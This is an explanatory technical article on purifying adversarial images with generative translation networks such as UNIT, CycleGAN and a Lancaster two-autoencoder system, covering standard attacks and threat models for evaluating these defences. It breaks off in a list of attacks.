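# Using generative domain translation to remove adversarial perturbations from images

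## What a purifier has to do, and which attackers it faces

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. An attacker can compute a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier assign a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image.

One defence uses a model called a purifier to clean every image before it reaches the classifier. Researchers have built purifiers from most kinds of generative model, meaning models that learn to produce images. One family uses image-to-image translation, a technique that can turn a daytime photograph into a night scene. Adversarial images form one domain (a set of images with a common distribution), clean images form another, and a network learns to translate from the first to the second.

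How well this works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The same purifier can look strong against one attacker and useless against another.

### How attackers make adversarial images

Let x be a clean image with pixel values between 0 and 1, y its correct label and f the classifier. An adversarial image is x + δ, where the perturbation δ has size at most ε and makes f(x + δ) differ from y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the definition for any measure of distance. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, which gives the constraint ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, most papers set ε to 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

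Such small changes work because their effects add up across many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a classifier that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by εmn. For a fixed ε, this change grows with n, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

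The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

1. Run x through the classifier and compute the loss L, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. For each pixel it tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening raises the loss.
3. Keep only the signs, and move every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

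The perturbed image is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)). With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images.

FGSM relies on a gradient measured at x for the whole distance ε, although the gradient may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and measures the gradient afresh at each. After every step it pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit:

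xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y))),

where Π is the pulling back. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the run. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

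They also used PGD for adversarial training, a defence in which the classifier itself learns from adversarial images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy against PGD, meaning that it still labelled 46% of the attacked images correctly. Adversarial training remains the usual comparison for a purifier.

Many papers also test against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed perturbation budget. It searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

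### The two duties

With a purifier T, the system computes f(T(x)). For every δ within the budget, f(T(x + δ)) must equal y. T(x) must also stay close to x when x is clean, or the classifier will misclassify some clean images.

Removing perturbations can conflict with preserving the content of an image. Heavy blurring, for example, destroys perturbations but also removes details such as whiskers and wheel rims. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports how purification affected accuracy on a sample of clean CIFAR-10 images. The classifier labelled 95.10% of the images correctly without purification. Accuracy fell to 88.82% after a single pass through a diffusion purifier, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it. It fell to 75.88% with a purifier built on an energy-based model, which changes the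 picture step by step towards what the model rates as likely.

The condition on attacked images concerns only the label, so T(x + δ) need not equal x, and it usually does not. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to local perturbations and finds that purifiers rarely reverse these perturbations and more often smooth them into a consistent direction. A purified image that closely resembles the original is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

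Purifiers differ in their training data, and those based on projection use only clean images. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator G to turn short random codes z into images like the clean ones. Given an input image x, it searches for the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. The hope is that G cannot reproduce the perturbation, because its training images contained none.

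Translation networks can also be trained on adversarial images. In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked their training images by several methods and trained a network to turn the results back into clean images. They used paired training, in which each adversarial image is matched with its clean original. Other translators use unpaired training, which uses a set of adversarial images and a set of clean ones with no record of which came from which.

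Projection makes no assumption about the attack. In *OTAD*, Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024) say it can therefore handle unseen attacks, but note that an attacker can still compute gradients through the generative model. Translation learns from direct examples of what it must remove, so it may learn to remove those examples and little else.

Both approaches are attractive because they don't require retraining the classifier. Adversarial training generates attacks throughout the classifier's training, and Lee and Kim point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that the defender must choose the attack method in advance. A purifier is an add-on, so in principle it can protect several classifiers, including ones already in use.

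### An example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, each image has only two pixels, x1 and x2, with no limits on their values. The clean images are (1, 0), with label plus, and (−1, 0), with label minus. The classifier computes the score x1 + 5·x2 and outputs its sign. It classifies both clean images correctly, but it puts a large weight on x2, which carries no information.

Let ε = 0.3. Adding (0, −0.3) to (1, 0) gives a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which flips the label. FGSM moves both coordinates, to (0.7, −0.3), and lowers the score slightly further, to −0.8.

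A purifier that sets x2 to zero fixes all of this. It leaves clean images unchanged. After purification only x1 matters, and the attacker can only lower it from 1 to 0.7, so no perturbation within the budget succeeds.

Now suppose a purifier was trained on FGSM images. In all of them x2 was 0.3 or −0.3, so the purifier learned to set x2 to zero only when its absolute value is at least 0.28. It repairs every adversarial image it was trained on. But if an attacker adds (0, −0.25) to (1, 0), the purifier leaves the image unchanged, and the classifier scores it 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. This perturbation is weaker than FGSM's against the bare classifier, yet it fools the defended one. A test that used only FGSM would miss this failure.

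### Four attackers

The attacker with the least knowledge has access to neither the classifier nor the purifier. In a transfer attack, this attacker trains a substitute classifier, attacks it, and sends the resulting images to the real system. Samangouei and colleagues simulated an attacker who starts with 150 images and labels further synthetic ones by querying the target. Transfer attacks work because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, but they are usually weak. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred images and 46% against direct PGD. In the two-pixel example, any substitute with positive weights on both coordinates leads FGSM to (0.7, −0.3), which the flawed purifier repairs.

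A classifier-only attacker has the real classifier, including its weights, and computes gradients through it while ignoring the purifier. Against the two-pixel classifier the result is again (0.7, −0.3), and the flawed purifier scores 100%. This test is especially easy for translation if the training and test images both came from attacks on the bare classifier, because the purifier then faces the same kind of perturbation it learned to remove. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such attacks oblivious and write that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". Carlini and a co-author had defined this attacker only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent.

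Query attackers send images to the complete system and see its outputs but not its gradients. They know less about the classifier's internals than a classifier-only attacker does, but they can test their images on f(T(x)), the system they want to fool. Even random guessing breaks the flawed two-pixel purifier, because two in fifteen of the perturbations of (1, 0) within the budget flip the label. Real query attacks use better search methods, and some, such as RayS, need only the predicted label. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) used RayS on a purifier with a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%. The figure fell to 66.6%, the same as for the underlying classifier without a purifier.

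The end-to-end attacker has both models and computes gradients through the two together. Start PGD at (1, 0) with steps of 0.05 in each coordinate. After four steps it reaches (0.8, −0.2), where the purifier does nothing and the score is −0.2. The mirror image of this attack defeats (−1, 0), so robust accuracy is zero. (A single FGSM step of 0.3 would have jumped clean over the gap, which is one reason not to rely on one-step tests.)

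Athalye and Carlini carried out such an attack on the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser, a trained network that cleans pictures for an ordinary classifier. They ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier with ε = 4/255, which cut accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to 0%. A typical translator is also a single pass through a differentiable network, so the same attack can be run on it.

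### When the gradient is hard to get

Other purifiers hinder gradient-based attacks by using operations that have no useful derivative, looping hundreds of times, or adding random noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to get around these obstacles.

Their backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the picture through the purifier as usual, but replaces the purifier's derivative with that of a simpler function when computing the gradient. The common replacement is the identity, the function that returns its input. The attacker then simply evaluates the classifier's gradient at the purified picture:

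∇ₓ f(T(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at T(x).

BPDA works because a purifier that leaves clean images nearly unchanged behaves roughly like the identity, T(x) ≈ x. The attacker exploits this good behaviour on clean images. BPDA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a projection method, from a claimed 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%, and it succeeded against Defense-GAN in 45% of attempts.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that the approximation is less suited to diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images in structured ways, so the approximate gradient no longer matches the true one. Du and colleagues measured the effect by computing exact gradients instead. Their program stores the intermediate images and recomputes each purification step during the backward pass, which roughly doubles the running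 time but keeps memory use constant. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was as follows:

| Purifier | BPDA | Exact end-to-end gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, continuous version | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion, discrete version | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 49.80% | 6.08% |

So a purifier that withstands BPDA may still fail against an end-to-end attack. Lee and Kim also found this with DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion. Its robust accuracy was 47.18% under BPDA and 0% under an attack using direct gradients.

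If the purifier adds fresh noise on each run, a gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise. The attacker therefore computes several gradients at every step, often 20, and follows their mean, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Robust accuracy should also be averaged over several runs. When Du and colleagues tested one diffusion purifier three times on the same 60 images, purifying each image once per test, robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%.

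AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defence, removes a different source of error, careless tuning of the attack. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, the gradient attack FAB, and Square Attack, a query attack that uses 5,000 queries per image. It was tested on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported.

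AutoAttack is tuned for classifiers that do not change at test time, and it can overstate how robust a purifier is. Lee and Kim measured 59.53% accuracy for one purifier under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD with averaging. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reflects more recent practice for evaluating diffusion purifiers, with 200 PGD steps, 20 samples per gradient, and exact gradients throughout.

All these figures are upper bounds, because a better attack can lower them. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is malfunctioning, such as a query attack beating a gradient attack on the same system, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes failing.

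### What papers mean by "white-box"

Papers use the terms "white-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently, so the label alone does not identify the attacker. Samangouei and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows every detail of the classifier and the defence. Zhang and colleagues use it for classifier-only attacks, which are computed on the classifiers without the defence. *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) calls that attacker "gray-box". *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) uses both terms in one passage for an attacker who has the networks but not the transformations that protect them. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of that paper's strongest defence to 0% using BPDA and averaging.

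Even a strong attack such as AutoAttack is a classifier-only test when it targets the classifier without the purifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that purification substantially restores accuracy under AutoAttack, but acknowledges that the evaluation did not differentiate through the purifier.

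## UNIT: translating between two image domains through a shared latent space

Translation purifiers take much of their design from systems built for ordinary photographs. One influential system is UNIT (unsupervised image-to-image translation), which Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) introduced in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*. UNIT can turn an image of a sunny street into a rainy version. The training data for this task consisted of 86,165 sunny daytime images and 28,915 rainy ones, taken from driving videos shot on different days and in different cities, with no known pairs between the two sets.

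### Matching two sets of images

UNIT relies in part on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of networks that train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In a translator, the generator starts from an image x₁ of domain 1 and should produce an image that passes for one of domain 2. Call this translator T. The discriminator D₂ estimates the probability that an image really came from domain 2. Both networks train on the same quantity:

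L_GAN = E[log D₂(x₂)] + E[log(1 − D₂(T(x₁)))],

where E is the average over training images. Updates to the discriminator raise this number, and updates to the translator lower it. If training succeeds completely, the translated images have the same distribution as the real images of domain 2.

A purifier needs more than that. Take again the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let each make up half of the clean domain. Their FGSM versions, (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.7, 0.3), make up the adversarial domain. Two translators from adversarial to clean are possible:

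| Adversarial image | True label | Output of correct translator | Output of swapped translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, −0.3) | plus | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (−0.7, 0.3) | minus | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Either way, half the outputs are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), so even a perfect discriminator cannot tell them from clean images. A reverse translator that makes the matching swap gets past the adversarial domain's discriminator in the same way. But the correct translator gives 100% accuracy on these attacked images, while the swapped one gives 0% because it hands the classifier a clean image of the other class, which the classifier labels correctly. A translator that swaps at random with probability p has the same output distribution and an accuracy of 1 − p.

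Liu and colleagues frame translation in terms of probability. Images from one domain can be used to estimate its marginal distribution, which is how common each image is in that domain. A translator needs the joint distribution, which also specifies which images belong together. Infinitely many joint distributions have the same two marginals, so unpaired images alone are not enough to determine the pairing.

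The problem also occurs outside toy domains with two images each. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, trace it to maps that move the points in a distribution but leave the distribution itself unchanged, such as mirroring a bell curve around its mean. Applying such a map before the correct translator produces another translator that matches the target distribution perfectly. They cite earlier work showing that these maps exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions.

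### A code that both domains share

To narrow the choice, Liu and colleagues assume that two corresponding images have the same latent code, an internal description from which either image can be rebuilt. In their example of a street scene, the code amounts to "car in front, trees in back". One decoder would render the trees lush green, as on a sunny day, and another would render them darker green, as in rain.

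In symbols, there should be encoders E₁ and E₂ and decoders G₁ and G₂ such that, for every pair of corresponding images,

E₁(x₁) = E₂(x₂) = z, G₁(z) = x₁ and G₂(z) = x₂.

Translation is then a matter of encoding with one domain's encoder and decoding with the other's: T(x₁) = G₂(E₁(x₁)).

In each domain, the encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder (VAE). An autoencoder compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it, and a VAE also adds random noise to the code before decoding. In UNIT, the encoder outputs a vector μ, and the decoder receives z = μ + η, where each component of η is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1.

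The VAE's two losses have opposing effects on its codes. The reconstruction loss is the absolute difference between the input and the rebuilt image. It pushes codes apart, so that the decoder can distinguish them despite the noise. The other loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the distribution of the code is from a standard normal distribution. With the variance fixed at 1, it equals ½‖μ‖², so it penalises codes far from zero. The VAE may drop a detail that contributes little to reconstruction, because encoding it can raise the KL term by more than it lowers the reconstruction loss.

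UNIT's default settings put little pressure on the encoder to discard anything, including a faint perturbation. The reconstruction term has a weight of 100, while the KL term has a weight of 0.1. The latent code is also large. In the main translation network, it has 512 channels at a quarter of the image's height and width, which is 32 numbers per pixel, compared with three in a colour image.

### How UNIT trains

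The complete system has six networks: an encoder, a decoder and a discriminator for each domain. One training step takes an image from each domain and does the following:

1. Encode both images and add noise to the codes.
2. Decode each code with the decoder of its own domain, which should return the original image.
3. Decode each code with the other domain's decoder. The discriminator of that domain compares the result with real images.
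4. Encode the translated image and decode it back into the domain it started from, which should again return the original.
5. Update the discriminators to separate real from translated images better, then update the encoders and decoders to lower their losses.

The total loss adds up these terms for both directions:

| Term | Default weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | Keeps codes near a standard normal distribution |
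| Reconstruction | 100 | Makes the code keep what its own decoder needs |
| GAN | 10 | Makes translated images resemble the target domain |
| Round trip | 100 | Makes a translated image lead back to its source |

None of these terms compares the codes of two corresponding images, since the training data contain no such pairs. Instead, UNIT ties the weights of the layers nearest the code, so the two encoders share their last layers and the two decoders share their first layers. The layers nearest the pixels stay separate so they can handle the differences between the domains.

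In the main translation experiments, Liu and colleagues tied the weights of only one layer in the encoders and one in the decoders. Tying up to four made little difference, which they attribute to the type of layer they used. They also warn that tied weights alone do not guarantee related outputs, because the same code could represent different things in the two domains and be decoded into two unrelated images. They rely on the GAN loss to align what the code represents.

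### Cycle consistency

The round trip in step 4 comes from another line of work. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced CycleGAN, which has no shared latent space. It trains a translator T from domain 1 to domain 2 together with a reverse translator R, and requires each to undo the other:

L_cyc = E‖R(T(x₁)) − x₁‖₁ + E‖T(R(x₂)) − x₂‖₁.

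Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences over all pixels. The full loss is a GAN loss for each direction plus λ · L_cyc, with λ = 10. Zhu and colleagues added the cycle term because a large enough network can map the input images to any random permutation of target-domain images and still pass the discriminator.

A shared latent space implies cycle consistency, but the converse does not hold. If corresponding images share a code, translating an image to the other domain and back must return the original.

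Liu and colleagues compared the two constraints by translating satellite photographs into maps. They trained without pairs, but the dataset contains the true map for every photograph, so they could check the output. They counted a pixel as correct if its colour was within 16 brightness steps of the true value. Averaged over five training runs, 56.9% of pixels were correct with only the cycle constraint, which makes the system a CycleGAN, 56.8% with only weight sharing, and 60.0% with both. The gain from combining the constraints is modest, and the tolerance of 16 steps is twice the size of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation.

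Neither constraint excludes the swap in the two-pixel example. Suppose each code is a single number, and the clean encoder maps (1, 0) to k and (−1, 0) to −k. A swapped system maps the adversarial image (0.7, −0.3) to −k. The adversarial decoder turns −k back into (0.7, −0.3), so reconstruction is perfect. The clean decoder turns −k into (−1, 0), which is the wrong class. The clean encoder then maps this image back to −k, and the adversarial decoder returns (0.7, −0.3), so the round trip is perfect too. Every term of the loss has the same value as in the correct system. Tied layers don't prevent the swap, because one of the adversarial encoder's separate layers can reverse the sign before the tied layer.

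Real translators do make such swaps. In *CyCADA*, Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017) translated photographs of house numbers into the style of MNIST digits. In some cases the output looks like MNIST and translating it back restores the photograph, but the output shows the wrong digit. Shrestha and colleagues found that translators also changed one digit into another in a simpler task, rotating MNIST digits by 90 degrees. The root-mean-square difference from the correct output was 0.65 for UNIT and 0.60 for CycleGAN. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) shows that the fault isn't specific to GANs, because it also occurs in translators based on flow matching, a newer technique that gradually moves one distribution into another.

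Both groups also offer remedies. Hoffman and colleagues pass each image through a fixed classifier before and after translation and penalise any change of label. On adversarial images, this loss would train the translator to preserve the error, because the label before translation is the one the attacker wanted. A defender would have to use the true labels instead.

Shrestha and colleagues added one matched pair to the unpaired images, which cut the error on the rotated digits to 0.20. They prove that one pair is enough if the correct translation has a sparse structure in which, for every input pixel, some group of output pixels has only that input in common. Translating line drawings to rotated photographs of shoes was harder and took ten pairs in practice. It is unclear whether adversarial perturbations meet the sparsity condition, because the change to one pixel depends on the classifier's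 gradient and so potentially on the whole image.

### Clean and adversarial images as the two domains

No published experiment appears to have tested UNIT as a purifier. Building one would be straightforward. Domain 1 would hold adversarial images and domain 2 clean ones, and once the six networks were trained, T(x) = G₂(E₁(x)) would translate each input before it reached the classifier.

The idea assumes that clean and adversarial images form separate distributions. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) describes this as a guess that, if correct, makes style transfer between them possible. *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020) provides some evidence for a difference inside classifiers, reporting a considerable mismatch between the two kinds of image in a network's high-level features, even though their pixels differ little.

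The strongest argument for using UNIT is that clean and attacked images share almost all their content. A photo of a cat and its attacked copy show the same cat in the same pose, so a shared latent code for the two certainly exists. Liu and colleagues found that translation was usually harder when it had to add detail, as from night to day, but a purifier doesn't have to add new objects or textures.

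Swapped classes are also less of a danger here than with digits and house numbers. In the two-pixel example, the correct translator changes no pixel by more than 0.3, while the swapped one changes the first pixel by 1.7. A loss on the distance between input and output would easily separate the two. Hoffman and colleagues describe an earlier translator that used such a loss, and write that it works well when the domains are similar in pixel space. UNIT doesn't include this loss, but a defender could add it.

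A translator that does nothing is a more serious problem. If both encoders and both decoders pass the image through unchanged, the reconstruction loss, the round-trip loss and the distance between input and output are all close to zero. Only the GAN loss penalizes this, so all the pressure to remove the perturbation comes from the discriminator. In the two-pixel example its task is easy, because (0.7, −0.3) is obviously not a clean image. In a real photograph it has to detect a change of at most eight brightness steps among fur, leaves and camera noise. Once the remaining perturbation is too faint for the discriminator to detect, training no longer pushes the translator to remove it.

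That remainder may still be enough to fool the classifier. Zhou (2021, *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*) warns that small residual noise can cause large perturbations in a network's higher layers, and therefore trains a denoiser on class activation features. UNIT's discriminators work on images and have no access to the classifier, so they cannot prioritize the traces that affect it most.

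Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Rethinking Self-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Adversarial Sample Recovery*, built a purifier from two VAEs with a shared latent space and no discriminators. However, *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) argues that a VAE without a discriminator can only reconstruct its input and cannot remove perturbations.

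UNIT's reconstruction loss is also a problem, because it requires the adversarial decoder to rebuild the attacked image, perturbation included, from the same code that the clean decoder turns into a clean image. Either the code carries the perturbation and the clean decoder must learn to ignore it, or the code omits it and the adversarial decoder must infer it from the clean content. Such inference is conceivable for FGSM, which always produces the same perturbation for a given image and classifier. But PGD with random starts can produce many perturbations for the same image, and a training set that mixes several attacks can also contain many. One clean image then has many adversarial partners, which contradicts the assumption that corresponding images determine each other.

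Liu and colleagues list a version of this as a limitation of their system, which gives one kind of translation for each input. Its successor, MUNIT, splits the latent code into two parts. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) describes one part as holding content that both domains share and the other as holding a style specific to one domain. A purifier with this design could store the perturbation in the style part and discard it. But the translator might not put the perturbation there, since translators can also encode hidden information in the images they produce.

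In ordinary use, the purifier also receives clean images, but during training the adversarial encoder receives only attacked images and UNIT's imitations of them. No term in the loss penalizes G₂(E₁(x)) for changing a clean x. A defender would have to add one or accept an unpredictable drop in accuracy on clean images.

Unpaired training also discards information when defenders make their own adversarial images, because they can record which clean image each one came from. UNIT does without pairs because matched photographs, such as the same street in sun and rain, are hard to collect. For adversarial images, unpaired training makes sense mainly when the attacked images come from elsewhere and the originals are missing.

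### How much detail survives

The closest test of UNIT on a faint signal comes from image restoration. Du, Chen and Yang (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representation for Unsupervised Image Restoration*, applied UNIT and CycleGAN to photographs with added Gaussian noise, treating noisy and clean photographs as the two domains. They argue that these translators suit clearly distinct domains, such as horses and zebras, but that varying noise levels and complicated backgrounds blur the boundary between noisy and clean photographs. They also argue that a shared encoder keeps only semantic content in its codes, so the decoder has to make up the fine texture. The result is blurred detail and altered backgrounds.

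They measured the quality of the output by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better. The following figures are for noise with a standard deviation of 25 brightness steps. The last column converts each PSNR into an approximate root-mean-square error per pixel:

| Method | Training | PSNR | Typical error, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unpaired | 19.08 dB | 28 |
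| UNIT | Unpaired | 20.21 dB | 25 |
| Du, Chen and Yang's method | Unpaired | 29.02 dB | 9 |
| DnCNN, a standard denoiser | Paired | 30.70 dB | 7 |

UNIT's output was about as far from the clean photograph as the noisy input had been. It may well have removed the noise, but it added about as much error of its own. With stronger noise, its output was closer to the clean photograph than the input was, with a typical error of about 36 at 50 steps.

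These numbers are discouraging for a purifier, because an attacked image at ε = 8/255 is already much closer to the original than UNIT's output was here. The experiment gives good reason to expect a loss of clean accuracy. It provides little evidence about robust accuracy, since a colour shift or slight blur can add a large error without changing the label, while a small leftover perturbation can change it.

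The latent code itself is also probably not the cause of missing detail. UNIT's code can hold far more than semantics, and its reconstruction loss rewards keeping texture. Detail may instead be lost during translation, where only a discriminator and a round trip constrain the output. Du, Chen and Yang address both possibilities. They replace the tied weights with a discriminator that compares the codes of the two domains, and give the noise its own encoder. They also compare blurred copies of the input and output, which keeps the background in place without forcing the translator to preserve the noise.

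With these additions, unpaired training came within two decibels of the paired denoiser. This is encouraging, but Gaussian noise is easier to remove than an adversarial perturbation because it is independent of the image. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image and chooses it to affect the classifier's output.

### Translating images for a fixed classifier

Purifiers need the classifier to recognise the translated image, and one UNIT variant has done well on this. *Unsupervised Latent Space Translation Network* (Friedjungová, Chobola et al., 2020) drops the VAE's noise and KL term and adds a discriminator on the latent codes. A classifier trained on MNIST reached 99.4% accuracy on that dataset and 97.0% on handwritten digits translated into the MNIST domain from USPS, a dataset in a different format.

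This is the arrangement f(T(x)) that a purifier uses, with a classifier that was never trained on the other domain. Friedjungová and colleagues compare their result with UNIT's 93.6% on the same pair of datasets. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Liu and colleagues trained their classifier jointly with the translator, on features from the discriminator.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains MUNIT, a translator from the same family as UNIT, to model how images vary between natural domains. It then uses the model to train a classifier that can cope with such variation, rather than to clean images before classification.

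None of these experiments used inputs that an attacker had chosen to defeat the translator. An attacker could easily attack UNIT end to end despite its random noise, because the noise is simply added to the latent code and gradients pass through the addition.

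## The Lancaster system: two autoencoders trained on unpaired images

At Lancaster University, Li and colleagues built a purifier that keeps UNIT's shared latent space but drops its discriminators. One VAE learns from clean images, then a second learns from attacked versions of unrelated images and must use the same latent codes.

Li and colleagues want to avoid matched pairs because they believe purifiers trained on them do badly when the attack or the kind of picture changes. They also write that people cannot easily label perturbations too small to see, though a program made all the attacked images in their own experiments.

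### Training in two stages

In stage 1, a clean encoder E_C and a clean decoder D_C learn to rebuild clean images. They minimise

L_C = ‖x − D_C(E_C(x))‖² + 0.001 · KL,

where KL is the divergence term that UNIT also uses. Li and colleagues then freeze both networks.

Stage 2 adds an adversarial encoder E_A and an adversarial decoder D_A. Each attacked image a goes through a loop of all four networks:

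1. E_A encodes the image: z = E_A(a).
2. The frozen clean decoder turns the code into a picture, c = D_C(z), which should be the clean version of a.
3. The frozen clean encoder encodes that picture: z′ = E_C(c).
4. D_A turns the new code back into an attacked image: a′ = D_A(z′).

Training adjusts E_A and D_A to minimise

L_A = ‖a − a′‖² + ‖z − z′‖² + 0.001 · KL.

The loop should therefore return both the attacked image and its code. For the first 300 of 1,500 passes over the data, training uses only the image term. The finished purifier, T(x) = D_C(E_A(x)), uses only two of the four networks. If a new attack appears, a defender can keep the clean autoencoder and rerun stage 2.

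*Self-supervised Learning for Speech Enhancement* (Wang, Venkataramani and Smaragdis, 2020) had used nearly the same loop to remove background noise from speech, with UNIT as its model. In both systems, the clean encoder narrows to a code of width 64 in four layers, and the other encoder does so in six. Both use one-dimensional convolutions, which suit sound because a recording runs along a time axis. Li and colleagues don't explain how they feed a two-dimensional colour picture into such layers.

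### A two-pixel image in the loop

In the two-pixel example, the clean images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their FGSM versions are (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.7, 0.3). Suppose that in stage 1 the clean encoder learned to use the first pixel as the code z, and the clean decoder learned to turn z into (z, 0). Together they rebuild both clean images exactly.

In stage 2, let E_A give (0.7, −0.3) the code 1. The clean decoder produces (1, 0), the clean encoder turns that back into 1, and D_A has learned to turn 1 into (0.7, −0.3). Leaving aside the KL term and the VAE's random noise, the loss is zero and the purifier's output is correct. But other codes also give a loss of zero:

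| Code for (0.7, −0.3) | Code for (−0.7, 0.3) | Purifier's output for (0.7, −0.3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | Correct |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | (0.2, 0) | Correct label, but not a clean image |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | Wrong class |

UNIT can also make the swap in the last row, but the result in the middle row is new with the Lancaster system. A discriminator would reject (0.2, 0) because no clean image looks like that, but the Lancaster loss does not penalize it.

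All three outputs at least have a second pixel of zero, so the perturbation there is gone, because the frozen decoder can only produce zero for that pixel. If stage 1 had instead used a code of two numbers and learned to copy both pixels, stage 2 could copy them too. The attacked image would then pass through all four networks unchanged, perturbation included, and the loss would again be zero.

### What makes the output clean

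So the loss never directly requires a clean output. Any cleaning must come from the limits of the frozen decoder and the narrow code that feeds it.

In the real system those limits may be fairly tight. If each position starts out with 512 numbers, as the layer widths suggest, the code is an eighth of the size of the input, whereas UNIT's code is larger than the image. The autoencoder has to discard some detail, and discarding a faint perturbation adds little to the mean squared error (only 0.0001 for a change of 0.01 in every pixel). Discarding fine texture that the classifier needs also adds little. Any trace of the perturbation that survives in c helps D_A rebuild the attacked image, so the image term rewards keeping it. An attacker who knows the purifier can also look for perturbations that survive the compression.

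The speech system gives some evidence that the loop can clean without a discriminator. Wang and colleagues mixed speech with London street noise at about a third of the speech's amplitude. Their network raised a standard score for speech quality from 1.18 to 1.52, and a score for how little the background intrudes from 1.99 to 2.26. They also tried adding a loss that requires the clean decoder to turn recordings of noise alone into silence, which gives the network direct examples of what to remove. When half the training data were such recordings, the background score rose to 2.48.

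This is only modest support for the image purifier. The PGD perturbations in the Lancaster experiments amount to a hundredth of the brightness range, and unlike them, street noise and Gaussian noise are independent of the signal they cover. Li and colleagues also have no equivalent of the noise loss. A defender could add one by feeding in perturbations alone and requiring a blank picture. But isolating a perturbation requires subtracting the clean original from the attacked image, and the method was designed to avoid needing such matched pairs.

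### The data and the attacks

The two training stages and the test each use images from a different collection. Stage 1 uses 10,000 images from COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. Stage 2 uses 40,000 attacked images from CIFAR-10. The test uses 10,000 images from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects.

This makes the test demanding, but it also means that the two training domains differ in far more than the perturbation. A discriminator could have distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from COCO photographs by content and sharpness alone, so training would have done little to make it detect perturbations. The Lancaster system avoids this problem because it has no discriminator.

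Li and colleagues used seven attacks. Besides FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, these were:

- BIM, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does
- DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes
- JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels strongly
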